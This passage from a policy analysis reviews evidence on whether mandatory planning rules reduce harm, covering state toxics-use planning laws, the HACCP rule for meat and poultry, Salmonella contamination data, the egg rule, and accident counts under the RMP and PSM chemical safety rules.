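Differences in technical assistance could account for a good part of the 20% effect Bennear found. Nearly every state had an assistance program by 1991, including states without planning laws, so the mere existence of a program can't explain the result. But states that cared enough about toxics to require plans may also have offered more or better advice. Including both planning duties and technical assistance in the same analysis would test whether planning still has an effect.

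The two policies may also depend on each other. A small manufacturer that has to write a plan may not know its options until a state engineer visits, and a plant that doesn't have to write one may never call the engineer. In that case, neither policy would achieve as much alone, and it would make little sense to divide the credit between them.

Bui and Kapon found a reason why comparisons between states might understate the effect. Plants released less when a larger share of their industry in other states had access to advice or seminars. When that share rose by ten percentage points, a plant's releases fell by about 10%, roughly as much as with a program in its own state. If ideas spread within an industry, plants in states without planning laws could have copied improvements from plants that had to plan, which would shrink the difference between the two groups. But an industry that was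 cutting pollution for other reasons in the early 1990s, as the programs were spreading, would show a similar pattern.

### The Massachusetts results

In Massachusetts, toxics use reportedly fell by 41% between 1990 and 1999, and about 80% of surveyed facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects in their plans. These figures are encouraging, but they do not show how much of this was due to the law.

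The 41% fall in Massachusetts has no comparison group, and toxic pollution was falling almost everywhere at the time. Nationally, the releases that plants reported to TRI fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, though releases and use are different quantities. New England states without planning laws also had above-average declines, so something regional, such as factories closing or moving away, may have contributed to the fall in Massachusetts.

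One reply is that the neighboring states learned from Massachusetts. Bui and Kapon's results give this limited support, because programs in bordering states made much less difference than programs elsewhere in the same industry. A metal plater in New Hampshire might still have heard about a new process from a plater in Massachusetts, but probably not because the states share a border.

Bui (2011), *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, an earlier draft of the study with Kapon, shows how misleading a before-and-after comparison can be. It estimates that the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990, which mostly funded advice and required plants to report their source reduction, cut the average plant's releases by 65% to 76%. Bui compared the years from 1990 onward with the years before, so the estimate may include the effects of other national changes after 1990.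 The later draft replaced it with an estimate based on the federal grant money each state received. An extra $100,000 in grants was associated with a fall of about 1% to 1.5% in the average plant's releases the following year.

The 80% figure has a different weakness, because a plant that carried out one cheap project out of ten counts the same as a plant that carried out all ten. Some plants had probably also decided on their projects already and listed them to fill the plan. To know how many projects the law caused, researchers would have to ask similar plants in a state without the law what they did over the same period. Bennear came closer to this with her second outcome, comparing source reduction at plants with and without a duty to plan.

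### Weaknesses in the data

According to Bui, regulators can't verify the releases that plants report to TRI. Errors that stayed the same every year would cancel out when researchers compared changes, but planning is likely to change how a plant measures its chemicals. A plant might find leaks it had never counted, and its reported releases would rise even if its real ones fell. Or it might replace a cautious estimate with a lower measured figure and appear to have cut its releases. The bias could go in either direction, so it is hard to correct for.

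Plants also enter and leave the database. Ranson, Cox and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Pollution Prevention on Toxic Environmental Releases from U.S. Manufacturing*, note that plants often report a chemical for a few years and then stop, either because they use less of it or because they have closed. Bui and Kapon avoided this by keeping only plants that had to report every year, which left them with about a third of the available data. But their sample excludes every plant that closed. It also excludes plants that cut their use so much that they no longer had to report, and those may be the greatest successes.

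Measuring releases in pounds also doesn't account for toxicity. Suppose a plant stops releasing 10,000 pounds of a mild solvent and starts releasing 100 pounds of a substitute that is a thousand times more toxic per pound. Its releases fall by 9,900 pounds, but the harm they could do increases tenfold. Planning laws may encourage such substitutions, because replacing one chemical with another is an obvious way to use less of a listed chemical. Bennear's first outcome was total pounds, and Bui and Kapon also added up chemicals by weight.

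Federal air pollution rules also complicate these comparisons. Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, at about the time states were adopting planning laws, and the Act covers about half of TRI releases by weight. If plants in the planning states used more of the chemicals that the Act restricts, the federal rules could produce a difference that looks like an effect of planning.

One solution is to leave those chemicals out, but the database doesn't identify them reliably. EPA's voluntary 33/50 program asked companies to cut releases of 17 priority chemicals. Bui and Kapon found that the Act regulates all 17, while TRI marks only two of them as regulated. TRI also marks at least half a dozen chemicals that the Act doesn't regulate. The Act covered 39% of the sample's releases in Bui's earlier draft and 51% in the later one, after she and Kapon had corrected the errors and changed the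 sample. They warn that the errors may have misled earlier researchers, even if they tried to control for the Act.

Eleven states set statewide targets for cutting toxics, with no penalty for missing them. After a state adopted its program, total releases from plants there were about 17% higher than would otherwise have been expected. The increase disappeared when Bui and Kapon excluded the chemicals covered by the Act. They attribute the unexpected increase partly to the Act and partly to the small number of plants and states.

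Finally, states chose whether to pass these laws. Bui and Kapon argue that TRI data can't have prompted the state programs they studied, because 27 states had one before EPA published the 1988 figures in October 1990. They also ran a statistical test using each state's ratio of debt to revenue, and found no sign that the timing of adoption was related to releases. The test assumes that a state's debt affects its factories' releases only through its pollution programs, which is doubtful because a recession can both worsen a state's finances and cut factory output. Neither the dates nor the test rules out the possibility that local anger about pollution, as in Woburn, led both to the laws and to cuts that factories would have made without them.

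### Why a firm might follow a plan voluntarily

If Bennear is right, requiring firms to plan led them to cut pollution, even though the requirement left most of the decision to them. One explanation is that firms found projects that paid for themselves while planning. This can only be true if source reduction projects reduce releases in practice, and Ranson and colleagues provide good evidence that they do.

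One study covered 334,000 pollution-prevention projects at 21,550 facilities between 1991 and 2012. It compared each chemical that a project targeted with other chemicals at the same facility, and then with the same chemical at other facilities in the industry. The average project cut releases of the targeted chemical by 9% to 16% in its first year. Changing raw materials had a large effect, while better inventory control had no detectable effect.

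The first comparison would exaggerate the benefit if a facility replaced the targeted chemical with another one on the list, because the other chemical's releases would rise. The second is less prone to this problem, but facilities that start projects may differ from those that don't. Managers also presumably wanted to do most of these projects, and projects that a firm thinks up because the law requires a plan might be less effective.

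Together with Bennear's finding that planning laws increased source reduction, this makes it plausible that the laws actually reduced pollution. It also suggests that a single project has a limited effect. To cut a plant's total releases by a tenth in a year through average projects, a law would have to get the plant to start new projects for most of the chemicals it releases.

How much managers can learn from planning depends on how well they already know their own plants. *The effect of compliance assistance on pollution discharges and violations* (2026) contrasts two views of polluters. If they are fully informed and rational, advice will tell them little. If they have limited information and attention but want to do the right thing, cheap technical help could be especially effective. The second view probably fits small plants better, and it is the one that would justify a planning duty.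 Bui and Kapon's result for technical assistance also supports the second view.

Another explanation, less favorable to planning, is that firms acted to avoid bans. Massachusetts firms had negotiated the law to prevent bans and had reason to think that bans would be reconsidered if the plans produced nothing, so the plans were less voluntary in practice than in law. A planning law passed without such a threat might achieve less. Comparing states can't easily separate the effect of the law from the effect of the threat, because the threat often leads to the law.

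Either way, there are probably limits to what firms will do without being forced. Coglianese and Nash report that many participants at a conference of researchers and officials thought the largest environmental improvements require heavy capital investment, and doubted that planning alone would prompt that investment. Robert Kagan's study of fourteen pulp mills, which Speir also reviews, found that mills run by the most committed managers had a quarter to a third of the water pollution of mills run by managers who complied reluctantly. But the industry's largest improvements over time came when governments tightened their standards.

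A survey of about 3,200 facilities by Richard Andrews and colleagues suggests that environmental management systems adopted because customers required them help mainly with problems local managers can control. Facilities with these systems were more likely than others to report progress on energy use, recycling, and leaks and spills. They did not report significantly more progress on air and water pollution, which tends to require new equipment and approval from headquarters. Speir points out that the survey measured only what managers believed had happened, and a manager who has just put in a new system may expect to see improvement. But managers had as much reason to exaggerate about air pollution as about recycling, so exaggeration probably doesn't explain the difference.

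The evidence from state planning laws therefore suggests that requiring firms to plan probably reduces pollution somewhat, at least where cheap improvements are available and regulators offer help. It gives little reason to expect firms to fix hazards that are expensive to control and mainly threaten other people, because none of these studies separated projects that saved money from projects that cost money. The studies also don't show whether checking the plans made any difference. Bennear compared states by whether they had a planning law, so a state that read every plan closely would count the same as one that read none.

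## Illness and contamination before and after food safety plans became mandatory

The 1996 meat and poultry rule covers nearly every plant in the country, unlike the state pollution laws. Most of the evidence on its effects therefore comes from comparing the years before and after the rule.

### Four requirements in one rule

The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the USDA agency that inspects meat and poultry, introduced several requirements together. According to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Managing for Safer Food*, they were:

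- a HACCP plan for each type of product
- written sanitation procedures, such as how to clean surfaces that touch meat
- tests by slaughter plants for generic E. coli, which indicates fecal contamination
- a limit on Salmonella at plants that slaughter animals or grind meat, which FSIS checks with its own samples

All plants needed sanitation procedures by January 1997. Plants with more than 500 employees needed HACCP plans by January 1998, smaller ones by January 1999 and the smallest by January 2000. If contamination fell over those years, any of the four requirements could have caused the drop.

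Plants were also changing for other reasons. In 1988 the television program *60 Minutes* reported on Salmonella in poultry, and chicken companies responded by installing chlorine rinses and bird washes. In 1993 undercooked hamburgers from the Jack-in-the-Box chain killed four people and made more than 500 ill. Restaurant chains began to require more of their suppliers, and some meat companies adopted HACCP before the law required it. A comparison of the years before and after 1996 therefore includes improvements that customers would have demanded without the rule, and leaves out any gains early adopters had already made from their plans.

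### Contamination fell, then rose again in chicken

FSIS measured contamination before the rule and has tested plants since. The table shows the percentage of samples that contained Salmonella, as reported in *The Interplay of Regulation and Market Incentives in Providing Food Safety* (Ollinger and Moore, 2009). Broilers are young chickens raised for meat.

| Product | Before the rule | 2000 | 2005 | Change to 2000 | Change to 2005 |
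|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broilers | 20.0 | 9.1 | 16.3 | −55% | −19% |
| Hogs | 8.7 | 6.2 | 3.7 | −29% | −57% |
| Cows and bulls | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.3 | −19% | −52% |
| Steers and heifers | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −60% | −40% |
| Ground beef | 7.5 | 3.3 | 1.1 | −56% | −85% |
| Ground chicken | 44.6 | 13.8 | 32.4 | −69% | −27% |
| Ground turkey | 49.9 | 25.7 | 23.2 | −48% | −54% |

By 2000 contamination had fallen in every product, though the figure for ground chicken comes from only five sets of samples. Over the next five years it kept falling in ground beef and hogs, but in broilers it rose, reversing about two-thirds of the earlier decline. Every plant had a HACCP plan throughout those five years, so having a plan didn't guarantee that contamination would stay down.

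FSIS warned against reading too much into these percentages, because weather, season and location all affect Salmonella and the tests don't cover the same plants each year. Those factors could explain a change of a few tenths of a point in steers, but they are less likely to explain falls of more than half in broilers and ground beef.

*Changes in Salmonella Contamination in Meat and Poultry* (Williams, Ebel and colleagues, 2020) covers a longer period and compares FSIS's results with roughly 100,000 samples the FDA took from shops between 2002 and 2017. Contamination fell overall, but not steadily or in every product. Williams and colleagues concluded that the data can't show what caused the changes.

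### The estimate of 190,000 fewer illnesses

The best-known estimate of the rule's effect on health comes from two FSIS researchers, Michael Williams and Eric Ebel. In 2012 they estimated that broilers caused at least 190,000 fewer cases of Salmonella poisoning in 2000 than in 1995, according to NCC Washington Report (2012), a chicken industry newsletter. Food Safety News' *HACCP Credited for Reducing Salmonella Cases from Chicken* (2012) describes the 190,000 as the total reduction over 1996 to 2000, but the USDA Economic Research Service (2017), like the newsletter, treats it as a fall in the annual number.

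Public health records count Salmonella infections, but they usually don't identify the food responsible. To estimate how many came from chicken, Williams and Ebel built a model that combined disease surveillance with surveys of contamination at slaughter plants. They estimated that the share of contaminated broiler carcasses fell by 56% between 1995 and 2000, and calculated how many illnesses that would have prevented. The reduction of 190,000 chicken-related illnesses is therefore partly a prediction based on lower contamination, not a directly observed decline.

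A rough calculation shows what the estimate implies. If illness falls in proportion to contamination, a 56% reduction prevents 190,000 cases only if broilers were causing about 340,000 a year beforehand:

190,000 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 340,000.

Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that Salmonella from all sources caused 1.3 million illnesses in 1997. Broilers would then account for about a quarter of them, which is plausible. By the same figures, total Salmonella illness should have fallen by about 15% if nothing else changed.

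Williams and Ebel estimated that contamination fell by only a further 13% from 2000 to 2007, and the number of illnesses this prevented was not statistically significant. They presumed that the gains slowed because HACCP was already in place. This fits the idea that firms find most of the easy improvements with their first plan, but it doesn't explain why contamination in broilers rose between 2000 and 2005, because a lack of new improvements should have left contamination level.

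### Whether illness followed contamination down

When FSIS proposed a stricter Salmonella limit for chicken in 2010, critics saw no reason to expect it to reduce human illness. They pointed out that contamination of chicken had fallen by about 60% since HACCP began, while the overall rate of human Salmonella infections hadn't changed. The poultry trade publication WATTAgNet describes their argument in *Will tougher Salmonella standards for poultry reduce human illness*.

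FSIS replied that the overall rate can't show whether a rule about one food works, because illnesses from chicken could fall while illnesses from other foods rose. It gave the example of Javiana, one of the many varieties, or serotypes, of Salmonella. Illnesses from Javiana roughly doubled between 2000 and 2009, but FSIS had found it only about 30 times in more than 500,000 samples of meat and poultry, so the increase must have come mostly from other sources.

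FSIS then compared serotypes one at a time. If chicken makes people ill, the serotypes common in chicken should rise and fall together in chickens and in patients. Over ten years, the correlation between the two was 0.81 for Enteritidis and 0.82 for Heidelberg, where 1 is a perfect correlation. It was 0.57 for Typhimurium, which also comes from pork and beef, and 0.02 for Newport, which is rare in chicken.

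We would expect this pattern if contaminated chicken causes illness, but WATTAgNet found several problems with the analysis. In 2012 an FSIS data committee ruled that samples taken to check plants can't provide valid national estimates of contamination. In 2006, midway through the period, FSIS had also changed how it chose plants for testing. The analysis used two-year averages for some serotypes, which smooth out years when contamination and illness diverged. Enteritidis also turned up in chicken samples more often in winter, while human cases peak in summer. This seasonal mismatch is the weakest objection, because bacteria multiply faster in warm weather, so a slightly contaminated chicken may be more dangerous in summer than in winter.

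A larger problem in evaluating HACCP is that FSIS's correlations begin in 2000, when every plant already had a plan. The correlations support the claim that less Salmonella on chicken means less illness, but they can't show that the plans reduced the Salmonella.

WATTAgNet also plotted reported cases of Typhimurium and Heidelberg over 25 years. Both declined from 1986 onward, with no visible change when HACCP was introduced. CDC's *Salmonella and Chicken* suggests that widespread vaccination of chickens against Typhimurium may partly explain the recent fall in those infections, and a federal advisory committee, NACMCF (2023), notes that the vaccine may also protect against Heidelberg. Chickens are vaccinated on farms, before they reach a plant with a HACCP plan.

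There are also ordinary reasons why cleaner carcasses might not reduce illness much. Americans eat far more chicken than they used to, as CDC points out. If the share of contaminated chickens falls by 20% while people eat 25% more chicken, they eat as many contaminated chickens as before (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Carcass tests may also miss later contamination. According to Food Safety News, Consumer Reports found Salmonella in 14% of the supermarket chicken it tested in 2010. At the time, FSIS was finding it on about 5% of carcasses at the plant. Different methods may explain some of that gap, but bacteria can also spread during cutting and packing.

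There is fairly strong evidence that contamination fell after 1996, but weaker evidence that fewer people became ill as a result. Williams and Ebel's estimate could be right even though total illness didn't fall, but it depends on a model, and there is little outside data to check that model against.

### Plans compared with managers' own decisions

Ollinger and Moore, working for the USDA, tried to separate the effects of the rule's parts by comparing about 340 plants. They combined the plants' Salmonella results with inspection records and a survey of equipment and contracts. They concluded that "management-determined actions" accounted for about two-thirds of the reduction in positive samples and "process regulations" for about one-third.

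Ollinger and Moore use "process regulations" to mean HACCP tasks, sanitation procedures and older rules on plant upkeep, and they measured all three using inspectors' reports of noncompliance. They acknowledge that Coglianese and Lazer class HACCP as management-based regulation, but they grouped it with prescribed tasks because once a plant has chosen its plan, inspectors enforce the plan like any other set of tasks.

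Management-determined actions are steps that the process rules didn't require. They include letting line workers correct unsanitary conditions, spending more on the plant than the rule required, buying equipment that kills bacteria, and signing contracts with customers who set stricter standards than the government.

The calculation for ground beef shows how they reached the split. Plants in which more HACCP tasks were out of compliance had more Salmonella. Each additional percentage point of noncompliant tasks went with about 2.1 more percentage points of positive samples. The average plant had 0.7% of its tasks out of compliance and 4.1% of its samples positive. Cutting noncompliance by a fifth would therefore reduce positive samples by

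2.114 × 0.2 × 0.007 ÷ 0.041 ≈ 7.2%.

Adding 1.9% for plant upkeep brings the figure for process regulation to 9.1%. A similar 20% change in managers' actions gives 16.9% at a plant that had taken two such actions. Managers' actions make up about two-thirds of the 26% total.

The split is much less informative than it sounds, because the "reduction" is hypothetical. Ollinger and Moore had one year of data for most plants, so they couldn't compare any plant before and after it wrote a plan. The study compared plants that all had plans, so its estimate would leave out any benefit that every plant gained from planning.

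Changing every variable by 20% also isn't a like-for-like comparison, because cutting noncompliant tasks by a fifth doesn't cost the same or take the same effort as having a fifth more plants with strict customers. For cattle, the method predicts that changing every variable by 20% would cut positive samples by 427%, which is impossible. Ollinger and Moore left cattle out of some averages for this reason, but argued that the relative sizes of the effects are still meaningful.

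They also counted only effects in the direction they expected, whether or not those effects were statistically significant. Broiler plants with a clean record on upkeep had significantly more Salmonella, as did hog plants that spent heavily on equipment and buildings, but the totals excluded both results. A plant with a Salmonella problem may spend more because of it, which would make the spending look harmful or useless even if it worked.

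Finally, a manager might buy a carcass washer because the hazard analysis showed where bacteria were spreading, or because the plant was close to exceeding the Salmonella limit. In either case, Ollinger and Moore would attribute the washer's effect to management. They couldn't determine how much of what managers did was a response to the limit, though they suspect customers mattered more. Nearly half of the effect they attribute to managers comes from contracts with buyers and suppliers.

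The result on HACCP compliance is more useful than the split. Plants that followed their HACCP plans more closely had less Salmonella in cattle and ground beef, and probably in broilers, but not in hogs. This is some of the only evidence that following a self-written plan is associated with less contamination. But well-run plants tend to have both better compliance records and less contaminated meat, so the comparison can't show that following the plans reduced contamination.

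### The egg rule

In *A retrospective review of the economic impact*, Minor and Parrett (2016) used a better method, a difference-in-differences comparison, to study an FDA rule against Salmonella Enteritidis in shell eggs. They estimated from CDC data on outbreaks from 1998 to 2008 that the rule prevented 308 to 434 illnesses a year. The number of outbreaks linked to eggs fell, but the average number of illnesses per outbreak did not.

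These numbers are small partly because they come from recorded outbreaks, in which at least two people fall ill from the same source. Only about 6% of the Salmonella cases that CDC's surveillance network recorded in 2007 were part of outbreaks, so the true effect could be many times larger.

But the rule wasn't in force during any of those years. The FDA published the final version in July 2009, and it took effect that September, according to GAO, which reviews major new rules for Congress. Minor and Parrett tested the effect of *proposing* the rule. An earlier version of their study, *A Retrospective Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Proposed Egg Rule* (2014), attributes the improvement to the published proposal and gives a somewhat higher estimate of 410 to 516 fewer illnesses a year.

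Producers may well have acted early, to spread the cost or to avoid being unprepared. They may also have been responding to states' own egg quality assurance programs. In *Egg Quality Assurance Programs and Egg-associated Salmonella Enteritidis Infections, United States*, Mumma and Griffin studied these programs as a possible cause of falling infections.

The egg rule is also only partly a planning duty. Quality Assurance Magazine's *FDA New Public Health Regulation to Improve Egg Safety* reports that producers must keep a written prevention plan and records. But the final rule also requires specific measures, such as refrigerating eggs at 45 degrees Fahrenheit within 36 hours of laying, so a farmer has much less to decide than the manager of a meat plant. The FDA also changed the proposal significantly before issuing the final rule, *Prevention of Salmonella Enteritidis in Shell Eggs During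 Production, Storage, and Transportation* (2009), so producers may have been preparing for a different plan from the one it required. If the proposal did prevent illnesses, that is evidence that the prospect of regulation changes behavior, but only weak evidence that planning works.

Once the rule took effect, the results fell short of the FDA's forecast of about 79,000 fewer illnesses a year, a fall of 37%. Lutter (2015), in *How Effective Are Federal Food Safety Regulations?*, checked the forecast by comparing illnesses from Enteritidis, which the rule targets, with illnesses from other serotypes. Lutter ruled out an effect as large as the forecast but couldn't rule out that the rule had no effect.

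The total in Lutter's comparison would hide the rule's benefit if Enteritidis infections from chicken rose as those from eggs fell. Enteritidis used to cause many egg outbreaks but now causes more outbreaks from chicken, according to AFDO (2021), an association of food safety officials. Lutter found that Enteritidis on broilers had only a modest effect on human cases, so a rise in infections from chicken is less likely to explain the whole shortfall.

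### Supreme Beef and the limit on Salmonella

The Salmonella limit in the 1996 rule was meant to show whether HACCP plans were working. FSIS took a set of samples at each plant and allowed a certain number to test positive, up to 12 out of 51 for broilers. A plant that failed had to change its process and go through a second set, and then a third if it failed again. After a third failure FSIS would suspend inspection, and a plant can't sell meat across state lines without inspection.

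The test was lenient because FSIS set the limit so that a plant at the national average from before the rule would pass 80% of the time. A broiler plant with Salmonella on 10% of its birds would pass almost every time, so it had no regulatory reason to improve further. Even a plant with Salmonella on 30% of its birds, 1.5 times the old average, would fail three sets in a row only about half the time if it changed nothing.

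By the end of 1999, FSIS had tested about 2,050 plants, and only about 100 failed the first set of tests. Of those, 22 also failed the second set and three failed the third. One of the three was Supreme Beef, which made ground beef from trimmings it bought from other companies. FSIS suspended inspection there, and the company sued.

In 2001 the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled for Supreme Beef. FSIS had defended the Salmonella limit as a measure of whether a plant was sanitary. The court held that the limit instead regulated the incoming raw material, because the trimmings already carried Salmonella when they arrived from a plant that had passed FSIS inspection.

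After the ruling, FSIS could still test for Salmonella and suspend a plant that failed to carry out its sanitation procedures or its HACCP plan. But it couldn't shut a plant down for failing the Salmonella tests. A bad result could prompt inspectors to look harder at the plan, but to suspend the plant they had to find something wrong with the plan or with how the plant followed it. The outcome standard had let FSIS act when the paperwork was in order but the meat was still contaminated, and the ruling took away most of that power.

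In the years after the ruling, contamination rose in broilers but fell in ground beef, the product the case was about, from 2.8% in 2001 to 1.1% in 2005. The ruling alone is therefore unlikely to explain the rise in broilers. One possible reason for the fall in beef is that FSIS still banned E. coli O157:H7, a dangerous strain, from ground beef. Beef companies also remembered the Jack-in-the-Box outbreak, and their largest customers wrote safety requirements into contracts. Chicken companies had strict customers too, but no comparable ban. The ruling probably mattered most where plants had little other reason to improve.

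### Naming the plants that did badly

FSIS turned to public disclosure instead. Ollinger and Bovay followed 185 chicken plants from 2000 to 2010 to see how they responded to it (*Producer Response to Public Disclosure of Food-Safety Information*).

In 2003 FSIS suggested it might publish each plant's results, and in 2004 it promised closer scrutiny of plants that did badly. The worst plants then improved. In 2006 it began sorting plants into three categories. Category 1 plants had no more than half the permitted number of positive samples, and Category 3 plants exceeded the limit. FSIS warned chicken companies it would favor publishing results if fewer than 90% of plants reached Category 1. All kinds of plants then improved. In March 2008 it began naming the chicken plants in Categories 2 and 3, and the better plants improved further.

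The share of chicken samples with Salmonella fell from 14% in 2005 to 5% in 2010. (Ollinger and Bovay's figure for 2005 is slightly lower than the one in the table above.) The plants had HACCP plans both when contamination was rising and when it was falling, so the requirement to have a plan can't explain the turnaround. Contamination might have fallen because plants designed or followed their plans better, but then something must have made them try harder.

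Ollinger and Bovay think the threat of publicity may have done more to reduce contamination than publicity itself. They reason that customers couldn't see which plants were clean, so a plant gained little from staying far below the limit. In the early 2000s, about 40% of plants had at most half the permitted number of positive samples, which suggests that the others could have done better too.

All federally inspected chicken plants faced the announcements at the same time, so this study also lacks a comparison group. Ollinger and Bovay controlled for permanent differences between plants, recalls, news reports and chicken prices. They couldn't fully separate the effect of threatened publicity from the effects of other changes that FSIS made in 2006. For instance, the agency began sharing genetic fingerprints of Salmonella with CDC, which made it easier to trace an outbreak to a particular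 plant and raised the risk of a lawsuit. FSIS also began testing poor performers more often, which probably didn't produce the fall, because it would make average results look worse.

Some of the figures about individual plants are less impressive than they look, because a plant can get a poor result by chance. The USDA Economic Research Service reports that plants with poor results had 49 to 1 odds of improving the following year. But a plant at the old national average had a one-in-five chance of failing, and if it failed, it would probably do better next time without changing anything. The fall in the industry average doesn't have this problem, because chance alone wouldn't be expected to improve results across all plants at once.

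### Salmonella policy since 2011

In 2011 FSIS cut the limit for broilers from 12 positive samples out of 51 to 5. In 2015 it introduced outcome standards for another bacterium, Campylobacter, on chicken parts. In *Survey of U.S. broiler establishments on Campylobacter Performance standards for parts*, Rivera, Thippareddi and colleagues report that the industry has since reduced Campylobacter by using more antimicrobial treatments and closer monitoring. This finding needs independent confirmation because it comes from a survey of the plants, with administrative support from an industry association. Still, it is another case in which contamination fell after the government set a measurable limit for plants that already had food safety plans.

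Illness has been harder to reduce. There were 16.9 laboratory-confirmed Salmonella infections per 100,000 Americans a year in 2017–2019, according to AFDO. Infections from the Heidelberg serotype had become much less common, falling from fourth place in 2003 to fifteenth. But NACMCF reported in 2023 that total cases attributed to poultry hadn't changed, because other serotypes kept making people ill. A plant can pass a test that counts all Salmonella equally while the most dangerous serotypes become more common.

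In August 2024 the USDA proposed a rule to address both this problem and the one Supreme Beef had created. The rule would have banned the sale of raw chicken and turkey products that contained more than a set amount of Salmonella and any of the serotypes most likely to cause illness. The department withdrew it in April 2025.

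## Accident counts under the chemical process safety rules

Chemical regulators have no equivalent of the Salmonella test, so researchers count accidents. Most of their counts come from reports that the plants file themselves.

### Who reports accidents

EPA's rule, RMP, requires each plant to file a risk management plan at least every five years and list its process accidents from the previous five. OSHA's rule, PSM, doesn't require employers to report process accidents to OSHA. Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues (2007), in *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule*, considered the RMP filings the best data then available on process accidents. EPA helped fund their study, and one of the authors worked there.

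Under RMP, a plant has to report an accident if, for example, one worker needs medical treatment or there is any property damage off site. The European Union's Seveso II Directive, a similar law, has a much higher threshold, such as six people on site being hospitalized for at least a day. In 2001, plants reported 188 accidents under RMP and 20 under Seveso II. Most accidents in the American database are therefore far from disasters.

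Many accidents never reach the database. Sites that hold less than the threshold quantity of a chemical don't file, and in 1999 Congress exempted many sites that store flammable fuels such as propane. EPA had expected about 66,000 sites to file, but only 15,145 did in the first round. Some that should have filed may not have. Plants that do file decide which accidents count, and they have wide discretion over how much damage to their own property is worth reporting. Until 2004 a plant could wait until its next plan to report an accident, but now it must report within six months.

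Other accident records have different gaps. A 1986 law requires plants to notify state and local emergency officials when they release more than a set quantity of a hazardous substance, but this requirement depends on the amount released, not the harm done. Insurers' records measure losses in dollars and exclude accidents for which nobody makes a claim.

### The 40% fall in damage claims

Damage claims from chemical accidents fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, according to an often-cited figure. The dates make this weak evidence that either rule worked. OSHA issued PSM in February 1992, halfway through the period, and gave employers until May 1997 to finish their first hazard analyses. EPA issued RMP in June 1996, and plants didn't have to comply until June 1999. The whole fall therefore came before the RMP deadline, and if claims fell steadily, about half of it came before PSM existed.

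Chemical companies had other reasons to improve in those years. After the Bhopal disaster, Congress made plants tell local officials which hazardous chemicals they held, and the industry started its own safety program.

Dollar totals also depend heavily on a few accidents. An explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, in 1989 caused more than $1 billion in losses, while 10,446 plants together reported about $890 million of damage to their own property in their first five-year accident histories. One very bad year near the start of a period can make claims appear to fall.

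### Two rounds of filings

Kleindorfer and colleagues compared the filings of 1999–2000 with those of 2004–2005. Reported accidents fell by 36%, from 1,896 to 1,214, but the number of plants also fell, from 15,145 to 12,065, so reported accidents per plant fell by about 20%.

For their main comparison, they followed the 10,446 plants that filed in both rounds. The table shows how many accidents these plants reported. An accident can appear in more than one row.

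| Type of accident | First round | Second round | Change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reported accidents | 1,477 | 1,160 | −21% | Yes |
| Any reportable consequence | 1,139 | 894 | −22% | Yes |
| Injury to a worker or contractor | 761 | 540 | −29% | Yes |
| Property damage on site | 311 | 279 | −10% | No |
| Any consequence off site | 325 | 305 | −6% | No |

Almost all of the fall came from accidents that injured workers. Accidents that affected people or property outside the plant, which were EPA's main reason for writing the rule, hardly changed. If accidents are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change in off-site accidents runs from a fall of about 20% to a rise of about 10%. The true interval is probably wider, because some plants had several accidents. Even so, the filings are fairly good evidence against a large fall in off-site accidents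 between the two rounds.

However, the comparison could understate the improvement. The plants held more hazardous chemicals in the second round, and the chemical industry as a whole was producing more, so accidents per ton of output may have fallen further than accidents per plant. Some plants also opened partway through the first period, which makes the first accident rate look lower than it was.

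The comparison also leaves out plants that stopped filing. Many had cut their stocks below the threshold or switched to safer chemicals, as some water treatment plants did when they replaced chlorine gas. RMP may therefore have prevented some accidents by giving plants a reason to avoid being covered by it. Kleindorfer and colleagues are cautious about this, because plants calculated their quantities in different ways and some may have stopped filing when they shouldn't have.

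### Fewer accidents or fewer reports

Plants may also have become less willing to report minor accidents. Between the two rounds, the number of accidents with reportable consequences fell by 245, and 230 of that drop came from accidents whose only consequences were worker injuries, damage to the plant's own property, or both. Managers have some discretion over whether to report these accidents, but much less over whether to report an evacuation, because the neighbors will notice it.

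Injury reporting was changing across American industry at the time. Kleindorfer and colleagues cite Lee Friedman and Linda Forst, who attributed 83% of a large national fall in recorded workplace injuries and illnesses to changes in OSHA's record-keeping rules. Those records are separate from RMP filings, but the same managers may apply similar criteria to both.

Other evidence suggests that plants did not become less willing to report accidents. Managers have the most discretion over reporting accidents that damage only their own plant's property, so those reports should have fallen sharply too if willingness had dropped, but they didn't. Kleindorfer and colleagues also reviewed 85 accidents that plants had reported as having no consequences. They thought that three probably did have consequences and that 24 were unclear, but they found no systematic bias. They still concluded that a change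 in reporting could explain some or all of the decline.

Reported accidents started to fall in 1999, the year of the RMP deadline. That timing is consistent with the rule working, but also with a change in reporting, because most plants' first accident history ended and their second began that year.

### Which plants had more accidents

Kleindorfer and colleagues also summarize a first-round analysis led by the biostatistician Michael Elliott. Under 3% of plants with fewer than ten employees reported an accident in five years, compared with nearly 30% of plants with about 1,000.

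Elliott's team also gave each plant a hazard score based on how much of each chemical it held. Each doubling above the threshold quantity adds one point, so a plant with a single chemical at 32 times the threshold (five doublings) scores 5. Fewer than 4% of plants that scored below 5 had an accident, compared with about 40% of those that scored between 50 and 150. Plants also tended to have more accidents if their parent companies had more debt, and fewer if their parent companies had higher sales. Kleindorfer and colleagues suggest that heavily indebted companies may put immediate revenue ahead of investments that would prevent accidents later.

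Plants under PSM had many more accidents than other plants in the database, and their size and hazard scores explained only about half of the difference. The difference doesn't show that PSM causes accidents, because OSHA applies the rule to dangerous processes, and a hazard score based on quantities leaves out other dangers, such as high pressure. Simply comparing plants inside and outside the rule would therefore make even a very effective rule look harmful.

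None of these analyses compares RMP plants with similar plants outside the rule. The obvious comparison is between plants just above and just below a threshold quantity, but those below it don't have to file accident histories. Kleindorfer and colleagues suggest comparing states instead, because some states run the program themselves and vary in how much they inspect. That would test whether enforcement matters, but not whether requiring plans does, because the requirement applies in every state.

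### What the agencies expected

When OSHA issued PSM, it predicted that the rule would cut the risk of process accidents by 80% within six to ten years and prevent 264 deaths a year. EPA thought this was too optimistic and assumed a 50% reduction. It then assumed that RMP would halve the remaining damage, for a total reduction of 75%.

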